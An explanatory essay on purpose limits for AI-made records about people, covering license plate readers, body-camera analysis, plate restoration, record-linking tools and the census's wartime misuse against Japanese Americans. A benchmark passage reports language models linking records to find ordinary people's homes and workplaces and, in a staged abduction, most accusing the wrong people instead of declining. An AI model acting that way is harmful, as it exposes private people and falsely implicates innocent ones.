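# Enforcing purpose limits on records that AI systems generate about people

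## What is a purpose limit, and what records do AI systems make about people?

Purpose limitation is the rule that whoever collects data about people for a stated purpose may not use it for an unrelated or incompatible one. Any use beyond the stated purpose is a secondary use. For example, if a school collects parents' phone numbers for emergencies and then gives them to a fundraising firm, that is a secondary use, and a purpose limit would forbid it.

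The rule dates from a time when records were kept on paper forms and in the first computer databases. Many records about people now come from AI perception systems, which use machine learning to turn images, video or sound into structured records such as a plate number, an identity or a description. In the United States the most visible example is the automated license plate reader (ALPR), a camera with software that records the plate, time, place and often the appearance of every passing vehicle. *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites an advocacy group's crowdsourced map that showed over 137,000 of these cameras at the end of August 2026. Over 80 percent of them came from one company, Flock Safety, which sells to police departments, cities, businesses and neighborhood associations. Buyers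 usually justify the cameras by pointing to stolen cars, missing people and serious crime, but the records are useful for many other purposes.

### Where the rule came from

The American version dates from 1973, when an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee, chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, heard more than 100 witnesses and concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. It proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles. The first four ban secret databases, give people a way to find out what a record contains and how its holder uses it, give them a way to correct it, and require the holder to keep data reliable and guard against misuse. The fifth, the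 purpose limit, requires that people have a way to prevent information obtained for one purpose from being used for other purposes without their consent.

That principle in effect gives the individual a veto. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, instead put the burden on the holder of the data. Under the privacy guidelines that the OECD adopted in 1980 and revised in 2013, the holder must specify its purposes no later than when it collects the data. It may then use the data only for those purposes, or for others that are "not incompatible" with them and that it specifies at each change. Any other use requires the consent of the person concerned or "the authority of law". The exception for law lets a legislature open a database to a new use without asking the people in it, which the 1973 principle, read literally, does not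 allow.

Europe had made the same allowance even earlier. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), written by the EU's data protection authorities, traces the history. In 1973 the Council of Europe adopted a resolution on private databanks that barred new uses without "appropriate authorisation". Its 1974 resolution on public databanks was looser: the purpose could change if the law explicitly permitted it, if a competent authority granted an exception, or if somebody amended the databank's rules. The last condition hardly limited new uses. The Council's Convention 108, open for signature from 1981, introduced the word "incompatible", and the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 added that a purpose must be explicit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, keeps the rule, with a case-by-case test of which new uses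 count as compatible.

The United States wrote the principles down, but according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), Congress applied them seriously only to government records, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and to credit reporting. Europe applied them to nearly all information processing, public and private. As a result, an organization in the United States may generally collect and use data unless a law forbids it, while one in the EU needs a legal ground before it starts. For an American police department with plate readers, the purpose limit often comes from a state statute, a department policy or the contract with the vendor.

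### Stated purposes and function creep

A purpose limit restricts little if the purpose is defined broadly. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that a generative AI developer that states its purpose very broadly will have trouble showing why it needs any particular data. Plate reader contracts also vary in how broadly they define the purpose. Flock Safety's general terms permit use for a "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose", with "prevention of commercial harm" among the examples. The City of Monroe, in Washington state, signed a contract that limits the system to crime, bona fide investigations and gathering evidence for law enforcement. The Jefferson County Sheriff's Office in Colorado goes further on its *Flock Cameras* page, ruling out immigration enforcement, traffic enforcement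 based solely on an alert, and any use outside law enforcement. A retailer's search for the car of a customer who owes it money might be allowed under Flock's general terms but would be a secondary use under the sheriff's rules.

Function creep is the gradual widening of a system's uses beyond those for which its owners introduced it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a little more of the same, and people see only afterwards that the system has become something different. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, a study of background checks, uses the term more loosely to mean the unintended use of data for another purpose, which is close to plain secondary use. An officer who looks up a neighbor's car makes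 a secondary use of the data, but this does not change what the system is for. Function creep in Koops's sense can happen even when every step is approved in writing.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, disputes this framing, arguing that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. The objection has some force for plate readers. From the first day, people can search a database of every passing car to answer questions its buyer never considered, without an upgrade or a decision to expand.

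### One car, one camera

Suppose a green Subaru with a roof rack passes a Flock camera at 8:14 on a Tuesday morning, on its way to a clinic. According to *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), the camera photographs the car, software reads the plate and, where it can, the state, make, color, body type and distinguishing features, and the system attaches the time and location. Flock says its system reads plate characters with more than 96 percent accuracy. The result is a read, the stored record of one vehicle passing one license plate reader. Under Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), a read consists of images of the plate and the vehicle, the vehicle's characteristics, the plate number and state, the date, the time and the camera's location. The camera holds the read briefly and sends it to a cloud server.

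The system also checks the plate against hotlists (lists of wanted plates) and sends an alert on a match. Some lists come from the FBI's National Crime Information Center or from the national center for missing children. Others are the customer's own, and these can quickly broaden the stated purpose. A Flock Safety brochure in a city council's papers shows sample alerts for a stolen vehicle, a missing child and a suspended student entering campus.

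The Subaru is not on any hotlist, and some plate readers would discard the read for that reason. The ACLU of Indiana points out that a targeted system can compare plates with a hotlist and keep only the matches. Flock's system keeps the read and, by default, deletes it after 30 days, though a customer's law or policy can lengthen or shorten this retention period. The deletion covers only Flock's copy. Monroe's contract makes the city responsible for downloading whatever it wants to keep and archiving it on its own storage, and the city decides how long to keep that copy.

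For those 30 days, users can find the read without knowing the plate number. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) describes how the software turns each image into text, so that users can search by color and make, or by details such as bumper stickers, a roof rack or a broken window. Users can also reportedly list the vehicles that visited a chosen place and flag repeat visitors. Another Flock Safety brochure advertises "convoy analysis", which picks out vehicles that travel together. So someone who has never heard of the Subaru's owner could search for cars near the clinic on Tuesday morning and find the Subaru.

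Each search also creates a record. Flock stores the username, date, time, search terms and the purpose the officer typed into the reason field. These entries make up the audit log, which does not include the search results.

A plate read can be linked to a person's name in one further step. In Washington state, a Department of Licensing database gives the registered owner for a full or partial plate. The Congressional Research Service adds that face recognition software may be able to identify people who appear in plate reader images. Flock says a read is not a record about a person, because it contains no name, address or date of birth and Flock's plate readers have no face recognition. Those facts are correct, but a read would still be personal data under the GDPR, which covers data that identify someone even indirectly.

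Face recognition produces a more direct record. The software reduces a face to a string of numbers, compares them with the numbers for known people and returns a ranked list of possible identities, each with a score. Video analysis logs events, such as the "person detected" entries in Flock's brochure, which give a time and address. Records made from body-worn camera footage can contain whole sentences. *OmniEye* (2026), a system developed with the police department of Rochester, New York, analyzes officers' footage and answers questions about it. It stores the machine's findings, the humans' corrections and the AI's answers in one log.

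In all these cases, the footage can be analyzed long after it was filmed, and that analysis may itself be the secondary use. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) deals with software that reads license plates in footage from cameras installed for other purposes. Its ethics discussion describes this as turning "imagery captured for one purpose into identity-bearing data for another". Generative software that sharpens a blurred plate can also produce a plausible but wrong one, and so wrongly link a stranger to the scene.

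### Three points of control

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) divides the handling of personal data in online advertising into five phases: collection, storage, analysis, disclosure and use. Three points are enough for purpose limits on AI-made records.

A limit at collection determines which records come into existence, for example by discarding every plate that matches no hotlist or by leaving faces out of the analysis. A limit at access determines who can reach a stored record, and for how long. Examples include logins, sharing settings and deletion, which closes the record to everyone, including its owner. A limit at use determines what someone with proper access to a record may do with it. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* describes safeguards at all three points: the cameras capture only vehicles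 and plates, only authorized users can log in, and each search needs a documented law enforcement justification.

Strictly speaking, only a limit on use is a purpose limit. Limits on collection and access are substitutes that block good and bad uses alike. Their main advantage is that they can be enforced without knowing the searcher's purpose.

### Three kinds of enforcement

The strongest way to enforce a purpose limit is prevention, which makes other uses impossible. For example, a deleted record cannot turn up in a search. In 1973, the HEW committee proposed a similar approach, restricting the Social Security number to programs with a specific federal mandate to use it, because scattered files are harder to assemble into a dossier without a common number.

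Detection makes use for another purpose visible but doesn't prevent it. Flock gives each customer two monthly reports, one on searches by the customer's own users and one on outsiders' searches of its cameras. *OmniEye* chains its log entries together so that nobody can alter one without leaving a detectable break. This protects the log against tampering, but not against someone entering a false reason in the first place.

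Punishment comes after someone has used a record for another purpose. The code proposed in 1973 would have made violations subject to criminal penalties and civil remedies. Vendors can also punish misuse. Under the terms announced in Flock Safety's *Building on Trust*, customers may not use the system to stalk or harass, and the company may suspend an account on reasonable suspicion.

Punishing misuse depends on detecting it, which depends on somebody reading the log. When the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its audit reports, the city replied that it had none to release because it had never run them.

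### Four ways a limit fails

In the simplest failure, the rule remains intact, but an insider with a valid login breaks it by using a record for a forbidden purpose. The Congressional Research Service cites an August 2026 Washington Post article about police officers who had used a vast network of cameras to spy on their exes. Audit logs and disciplinary codes suit this case best.

An organization outside the stated purpose can obtain records through someone entitled to share or search them. The owner may have switched on sharing, or an authorized user may run a search as a favor. In May 2025 a user at a Texas sheriff's office searched license plate reader networks across the country for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". One of those networks belonged to the police in Prosser, Washington, a state committed to protecting access to abortion. Every user involved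 may have followed their own department's rules, but the records reached an agency with a different purpose.

A vendor opens access when it stores the records and gives someone access without the owner's explicit authorization. In August 2025, Colorado journalists found a case involving US border agents, which Flock Safety attributed to a pilot program it had not disclosed. Contracts can also allow this. Flock reserves the right to disclose license plate data to officials or third parties if it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary for certain purposes, including complying with legal process and addressing security or fraud problems. Unlike in the previous failure, the vendor makes the decision, but an audit log may not show this because an outside agency's search can look the same whichever party granted access.

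Last, a legislature, or any other body with power over the rule, can change the purpose so that a forbidden use becomes permitted. The 1974 resolution and the OECD guidelines both provide for this, so it doesn't violate either, although the person in the record may see little difference. Detection and punishment don't help, because no rule has been broken. Prevention helps only if no reads remain in storage, because a new law can give access to any read that hasn't been deleted.

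## Why are AI-made records harder to hold to one purpose than a paper file?

A paper file has some built-in limits. Somebody opens it for a reason, it holds answers only to the questions on the form, and a clerk has to find and copy it before anyone can use it for another purpose. A determined official can get past these limits, but it takes time. AI perception systems remove most of them in five ways, largely through the features that make the systems useful to the police.

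### The cameras record everyone

Police create an arrest file because they arrested a particular person, but a license plate reader records cars as they pass, with no reason specific to any one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of law enforcement agencies in 49 states can search and share data from Flock's plate readers. The stated purpose has to be broad enough to cover the whole network, and nothing in a single plate record shows whether a later search is proper.

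*OmniEye*, a system that researchers built with the Rochester police, does much the same with video. It turned 993 body-camera recordings into 17,096 records, each covering about 30 seconds. It labeled 67.4 percent of these records "Boring" and 3.5 percent "Must absolutely watch", but it kept a description of the boring ones too.

The police have a good argument for recording every passing car, since nobody knows in advance which one will matter. A system that discarded every plate not already on a hotlist would not help solve some of the cases the police now credit to the cameras. But the same records also let an officer search by place or pattern without first having a suspect. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objects to Flock's convoy analysis and its searches for vehicles seen in several places, because these tools use the network "to generate suspicion itself".

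### The searcher chooses the use

People can use a photograph to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it was taken. Flock Safety (2025) introduced FreeForm in February 2025 for searching all its plate readers and video cameras for vehicles described in plain language, such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe". The company's *Flock FreeForm* page now gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a sample search of connected video feeds and offers alerts for likely matches.

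404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes at least hundreds of police searches for people on Flock's cameras, including one for "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. According to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, Flock denies that anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, but an officer can still describe a person's color together with their hair, tattoos and clothing. The search text shows what officers asked for but doesn't prove that the software matched on it.

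Plain-language search also removes the work that used to discourage idle questions. An operator at the Elk Grove police department told Flock that finding one car could mean looking through 6,000 hits, whereas FreeForm brought up three cars with one click. It saves the same work whether the officer wants a kidnapper's car or a car with a particular bumper sticker.

Officers can search AI-made camera records by typing a description, which makes a purpose limit hard to write. A city that installs the cameras can't list every search officers might type, so it has to describe acceptable reasons instead, and the software can't detect an officer's reason. An officer could type the same search, "red pickup with a ladder rack", to find a burglar or to find his ex-wife's new boyfriend.

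### Later software can get more out of old footage

When footage comes into OmniEye, an AI model analyzes each 30-second window, using the sound and one frame per second. It writes a description, a transcript, a priority label and a score for how unusual the scene is. This record is general because it is made before anyone asks a question. Later, an officer types a question, such as whether anyone drew a firearm during a certain shift. The software searches the stored records for likely windows, and the model analyzes the original video and sound of up to six of them with that question in its instructions.

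The designers added the second pass partly because the first record may not mention what a later question asks about. The system has ready-made searches for events such as handcuffing and foot pursuits, and it builds a search for anything else from the user's own words. So nobody can tell from a department's existing records what it might learn from its footage, because that depends on what someone asks next and how good the model is at that time.

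The department doesn't use the system daily yet. The rollout starts with archived recordings, moves on to training staff and then to the department's existing analysis workflow, and ends with other police agencies. The researchers drew their test sample from more than 90,000 recordings spread over several years.

In a test, two people labeled 500 windows without seeing the software's output. Among the 25 windows that the software scored as most unusual, one of the two rated 60 percent as high priority, compared with 18 percent of the whole sample. But a reviewer who skipped everything labeled "Boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 windows that the same person thought worth reviewing. The researchers tried the question-answering pass on only two recordings, so its accuracy is largely unknown.

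Reanalysis can also put footage to a use the camera was not installed for. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* studies license plates caught by chance in footage from cash machines, dashcams, phones and street cameras, usually blurred and at a bad angle. The researchers made artificial plate images at angles of up to 89 degrees, both sideways and vertically. They trained five AI models to restore the images and ran text-recognition software on the results. The software reached at least 90 percent accuracy on 90 to 92 percent of the angle combinations, and failed mainly where both angles exceeded about 80 degrees.

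They also tried photographs of real plates, which they warped to steep angles because the collections contained none beyond 60 degrees. Restoration raised the share of plates read entirely correctly from 42.5 to 80.8 percent in a set of parking scenes, and from 66.0 to 96.5 percent for Brazilian cars with the newer Mercosur plates. The artificial images did not include motion blur, dirt or darkness, so results on the street would probably be worse.

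The models also got plates wrong in the tests. In one hard example, the true number was 269022, and all five models restored it as 069022. The two generative models did worst. Their training rewards an image that looks like a real plate, even if it isn't the plate in the photograph. On the parking-scene photographs, one of them produced confident but wrong characters even for plates that were readable beforehand. On older Brazilian plates, the other cut the share of exact readings from 63.2 to 53.6 percent. Someone whose plate number the software produced by mistake would have little chance of finding out, since nobody expects a cash machine's camera to create a record of cars.

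### Software can join records held by different organizations

Software can now easily link files by a license plate, a face, or a place and time, as well as by the Social Security number, which the HEW committee wanted to restrict. Flock has built a tool called OS Investigate that connects plate reads with police case files, arrest records, 911 logs and commercial identity databases. The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026) summarizes an investigation by WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages.

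Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 look for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer instead supplies a place, a period and a behavior. One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another finds people arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and produces a detailed "workup" on three of them. The tool can attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* gives the example of a possible witness, whom police could trace because they drove near a crime.

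Flock says the tool is still in development with a small group of police partners and may change, but it did not dispute the features. WIRED's reporters could not see what checks run on Flock's servers, so some of these searches might not work as written.

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Kierston & KierstonBench*, measured how well language models can join records by themselves. They simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, generated each resident's day, and derived phone, bank, court and plate records from it, so they knew the right answer to every question. They divided the records among 15 sources that stand for separate holders, and no identifier is common to all of them. A model has to link records from one source to the next, for example from a plate read to the car's registration, and from the owner's Social Security number to a bank account.

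Sixteen models each attempted 32 kinds of task once, with 20 minutes per attempt. A fully correct answer scored 1, declining to answer scored 0, and wrong identifications lowered the score by up to a full point. The table shows average scores for the five best models and the weakest.

| Model | Linking records and routines (22 tasks) | Investigating a fresh incident (7) | Checking a false witness account (3) | All 32 |
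|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 | −0.38 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | −0.56 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The models were much better at finding information about ordinary people than at solving crimes. All 16 worked out who owned a messaging account and who was on the other end of a phone call. Fifteen found where a person worked, and nine found a home address. But no model identified the perpetrator in any of the five tasks that asked for one, and in the staged abduction, 12 of the 16 accused the wrong people instead of declining. In the staged school shooting, two Claude models favored armed adults who had left the area, although the shooter was a student who had died at the scene.

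One task was to identify people taking part in a protest. GPT-6 Astra refused before making any queries, citing the sensitivity of political participation. Seven other models submitted lists, most of them poor. A model's refusal is therefore an unreliable purpose limit, because an agency can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

The benchmark's models could query all 15 sources from the start, while real investigators would have to request bank or phone records from the companies that hold them. Limits on access therefore still matter, and they matter more now that joining the records takes minutes.

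### A trained model outlasts its records

Deleting a record doesn't delete what a model has learned from it. The plate researchers trained some of their restoration models on the real photographs, then posted the models in a public archive so others could check the results. Anyone can now run those models on other footage without having the photographs.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that European law has a gap in purpose limitation. They imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings for research into diagnosis. As long as the data identify the patients, the GDPR holds the hospital to its stated purpose. The researchers then anonymize the data and train a model that predicts depression from a voice. Since the GDPR covers only personal data, its purpose limit applies to neither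 the anonymized dataset nor the model, and an insurer could obtain either one.

Suppose the insurer then runs the model on recorded calls from people applying for a policy. The GDPR applies again, because the insurer is estimating something about an identifiable person, but an applicant who refuses consent may not get the policy. The hospital's promise doesn't help, because the hospital made it to its patients and the applicant wasn't one of them. Some patients' consent to research has reduced the privacy of anyone whose voice a company can record.

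Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would attach the purpose limit to the model. Nobody could train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which the data was originally collected. Anyone training on an anonymized dataset would have to show where it came from and why it was collected. Developers of models with high-risk secondary uses would have to register with a supervisory authority.

The insurer is hypothetical, although the paper also cites a real case in which UK Biobank, a medical research database, shared anonymized datasets with insurers. The argument is strongest if the model is truly anonymous, because the GDPR might cover a model from which someone could extract a patient's recording. A strict rule would also block harmless reuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that people will volunteer data more readily if they can trust that it will be used only for its original purpose.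 Tracing seems the harder problem, since a developer may combine many datasets that have already been passed on several times, and they acknowledge that purposes become untraceable in such chains.

The argument carries over to plate readers. A city's rule about who may search its reads may not mention a model trained on them.

### What software can do that a filing cabinet cannot

Software also allows controls that paper never had. A license plate database can log every search, delete every read on a set date and encrypt what remains. On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that it was cutting its default retention period from 30 days to seven. It also announced automatic lockouts for unusual activity and said that by the end of the year officers would have to attach a case code to each search.

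Expiry helps most against the recording of everyone and later reanalysis, because nobody can run next year's model on footage that no longer exists. It also leaves less history to combine. One OS Investigate prompt looks for the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over the past 14 days, and if plate reads were kept for seven days, it would cover only half that period. The search for three shops in three days would still work. Expiry does nothing about copies that customers have downloaded, and Rochester's body-camera archive goes back years.

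Logging helps when a person chooses what to search for. A plain-language search leaves the officer's question in the log, which reveals more than a plate number alone. The website Have I Been Flocked has published audit logs from many agencies, after its organizers sent public-records requests to more than 6,500 agencies. But The Next Web reports that critics doubt controls designed for manual searches will catch the leads OS Investigate generates automatically. A log also covers only its own system, so if someone copies Rochester's video and runs it through another program, OmniEye's log won't record that use.

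Encryption makes records harder to join by keeping one organization from reading another's, but it does little once an authorized user has opened them. None of these controls applies to a trained model. If a company trains a model on a city's reads and the city deletes the reads a week later, the model still works, and the city's audit log doesn't show how anyone uses it.

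## What happened when governments wanted census answers for wartime purposes?

People in the United States answered the 1940 census so that the government could compile statistics, and within three years wartime officials were using their answers to locate Japanese Americans. Most of what is known about this use comes from the archival work of the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer. It happened even though the purpose limit on the census was about as strong as such limits get. The limit was written into a statute and printed on the form, and the Census Bureau had a record of refusing FBI requests.

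### The promise on the form

Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace the confidentiality rule to late nineteenth-century statisticians, who worried that companies would not answer honestly if regulators or competitors might read the forms. Congress protected business answers in the law for the 1910 census. Households had only a proclamation, in which President Taft promised that the census had nothing to do with taxes, the army, jury service or law enforcement.

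Officials broke that promise within a decade. During the First World War, they argued that a proclamation did not have the force of law, and used individual answers from the 1910 census to prosecute people who had not registered for the draft. In 1922 the census director admitted that the Bureau was regularly giving the tax authorities children's ages to help them enforce a tax on businesses that employed child labor.

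Congress closed the gap in 1929 with the Bureau's support. The new law limited everyone's answers to statistical uses, let only sworn census employees see them, and barred any use "to the detriment" of the person concerned. The next year the Attorney General upheld the Bureau's authority to refuse the Labor Department a list of women in Rochester, New York, with their addresses and occupations. According to Snopes, the 1940 form carried a notice that answers "Cannot Be Used for Purposes of Taxation, Regulation, or Investigation".

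### The director who wanted the rule lifted

In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted an amendment to give the FBI and military intelligence access to individual census answers. *Discussion*, a 2006 article by Anderson and Seltzer, cites a memo in which J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, attributed the draft to the Census Bureau's flat refusal of many requests about people under investigation, including a Japanese American. William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition. The administration dropped the draft in early 1940 because it feared that people would not answer the coming census and because it was an election year.

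After the election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, had handled political appointments for the 1940 census, and within days he began working to revive the amendment. The Senate passed his version in August 1941, but the House committee was suspicious and the bill stalled.

Four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt reminded the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the Bureau, that the confidentiality rule still applied. He proposed an executive order to get around it. That effort failed too, and the budget director refused to put a repeal in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill. Capt then arranged for the Commerce Secretary to send the repeal to the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment, and the committee quickly approved it. The New York Times reported that agencies wanted the data to find Japanese residents and others who had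 evaded orders to leave coastal areas.

The amendment became law in March 1942 as section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act. It allowed the Commerce Secretary to give any record the department held to any agency whose head requested it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". It covered records the department already held, so it applied to answers people had given under the promise on the 1940 form.

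The same law protected the census under Austin and Capt until Capt got it changed. Anderson and Seltzer stress that the push for repeal came from the administration, above all from the Bureau's own leadership, and not from Congress. A purpose limit usually depends on the record holder to defend it, but after one appointment this record holder became the limit's main opponent. Six days before the repeal became law, Capt telegraphed Calvert Dedrick, the Bureau statistician who was helping the Army with the removal of Japanese Americans, and told him not to be hampered by "old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

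### Tables that named nobody

In February 1942 President Roosevelt signed an order that let the military exclude people from designated areas. The Army's Western Defense Command then removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, two-thirds of them citizens born in the United States, and sent them to inland camps. The Census Bureau's best-documented part in the removal was supplying the command with tables, without names, that showed where people of Japanese ancestry lived, in some places block by block.

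Suppose a table shows 14 people "of Japanese race" on one city block and none on the next. The table identifies no one, but a soldier could use it to decide which block to search. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables meso data, meaning counts for areas small enough that someone can use them to find members of a vulnerable group. They distinguish meso data from macro data, such as state totals, and micro data, the records of individuals. The 1929 law protected individual records, so the Bureau could argue that the tables complied with it.

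Officials had wanted these figures before the war. *Before Pearl Harbor* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2023) quotes a note of November 14, 1941, in which the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter asked for census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties". Carter complained that each district was doing its own count, at great effort. So the government could probably have carried out the removal without the census, though more slowly and with worse information, but nobody has measured how much difference the tables made.

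Anderson and Seltzer wrote their 2006 article in reply to the statistician Hermann Habermann, who had argued that government statistics inevitably help some people and harm others, and that the government of 1942 understood the removal as the common good. They accept the first point for uses such as dividing up public money, but argue that finding people by race to expel them is different because it turns a statistical system into a surveillance system. The claim about the common good also looks weak, since even Hoover, whose agents had wanted the census records, thought nobody had made the security case for a mass evacuation.

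### The list of names

On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating threats to the president. The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007) traces the request to a report that Juichi Uyemoto had spoken of having the "guts to kill Roosevelt". By the time of the request, Uyemoto was in a mental hospital with schizophrenia. The alleged remark was 17 months old, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*.

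The Bureau delivered the list in seven days. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that it gave each person's address, age, sex, citizenship status and occupation. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* reports that the youngest person on it was one year old and that the final person listed in one section was a Census Bureau employee. The Sun reported 76 people on the list, while the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post reported 79. It is unclear whether the Secret Service put any of them under surveillance.

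Seltzer guessed from the speed that such requests were already routine, and there is other evidence of heavy use. In August 1942 Stuart Rice, who ran the statistical standards office at the Bureau of the Budget, wrote to three agencies to complain that they had not sent him copies of their requests for census data. His letters listed 31 requests for business data in 96 days. The rule he was trying to enforce covered only requests "of a statistical character", so an agency that wanted names for an investigation did not have to notify him. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, said in its 2007 announcement that the Census Bureau had also given the FBI information about other people counted in 1940.

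### Sixty years of denial

For decades the Bureau said that it had never released individual answers. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission on the wartime removal, Okamura writes that the Bureau's advertising from the 1960 census on relied mainly on a story that it had refused to give the War Department the names of Japanese Americans in 1942.

In 2000 Seltzer and Anderson published evidence of the block tables. Kenneth Prewitt, then the census director, apologized and wrote that senior staff had "proactively cooperated with the internment". He left open whether the Bureau had also released individual records. Proof that it had came in 2007. Seltzer and Anderson had found the correspondence in the records of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled requests between agencies, and the list itself in Roosevelt's presidential library. Prewitt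 called the new evidence convincing.

In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, Kincannon (2009), who directed the Bureau from 2002 to 2008, objected to their suggestion that someone might have hidden the evidence. He pointed out that the Bureau's archives from the period are incomplete and poorly organized. They also contain two documents from December 1942 that list releases of individual-level data. These points fairly answer the charge of a cover-up, but they make the denials look worse, since the Bureau could have checked its own files.

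As far as anyone has shown, the 1943 release broke no law, because Congress had already changed the rule. That is the last of the four ways a purpose limit can fail. But one wartime case can't show how often such limits fail. The statute held off the FBI for more than two years, and refusals like Austin's attract less attention from historians than the release of a list of names.

Dutch municipalities kept permanent population registers, with a card for each resident that included their religion. When Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers took over the offices that held the cards, so they didn't need a legislature's approval to use them. They ordered Jews to register, and the municipal registers made it hard to avoid doing so or to live under a false name. In March 1943 members of the resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry and burned part of it. About three-quarters of the country's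 roughly 140,000 Jews were killed, a much higher share than in Belgium or France, though historians also point to other causes, including the type of occupation government. Seltzer and Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* covers the role of population data systems in human rights abuses more generally.

### Has the restored rule held?

Congress let section 1402 lapse in March 1947, which restored the 1929 protections. The first test came that year, when the Munitions Board asked for confidential business data. After long consultations, the government agreed to release the data only if the companies waived confidentiality.

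The next breach involved the copies that companies often kept of their completed census forms. The Federal Trade Commission demanded these copies from the St. Regis Paper Company for an investigation. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the commission, because the statute restricted only officials who held the forms and did not mention a company's own copies. The promise on the form had made no such distinction, as Justice Black protested in dissent. While the case was pending, the census director wrote that some of the largest companies had stopped sending reports for a few of the Bureau's basic series.

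At congressional hearings in 1962, Emanuel Celler, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, argued that the administration of justice should not be reduced to "blind man's buff" between departments of the same government. If the Census Bureau held evidence of an antitrust violation, Celler wanted prosecutors to have it. The Bureau replied that once people expect their answers to be used against them, they will give false ones, and the government will lose both the evidence and reliable statistics. Congress sided with the Bureau and protected the copies.

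The census rules are now in Title 13 of the US Code. *Census Privacy*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, gives the maximum penalty for a prohibited disclosure as a $5,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. According to Anderson's *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (2022), Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers in 1976. The Census Bureau seems to have protected named individuals' answers well since 1947. EPIC lists four episodes in which the Bureau wrongly released census data or came under pressure to do so, and the only one after 1947 involved tables rather than named individuals.

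Other statistical agencies had weaker protection. In 1991 the Justice Department decided that the Energy Information Administration had to give data it had collected from oil companies to any federal agency that requested it for official use, including law enforcement. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 gave all federal statistical agencies a common rule. If an agency collects data under a pledge to use it only for statistics, it may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. This is close to the veto that the HEW committee proposed in 1973. But the Patriot Act of 2001 had weakened confidentiality for federal education statistics, and another law in 2002 kept that change.

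None of these laws covers tables like those the Army used in 1942. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code from the 2000 census. The release was legal and the data were already public, but it caused an outcry when it became known in 2004. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd".

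A new dispute about tables began on June 4, 2026, when the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion," which means making small random changes to figures before publishing them. If an exact table shows one woman over 80 of Japanese ancestry on a block, anyone who knows the block may recognize her and learn whatever else the tables show about her. With noise, the true count might be zero or three. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) explains that the Bureau must now "coarsen" its data, meaning publish less detail, or withhold data where that is the only way to protect privacy.

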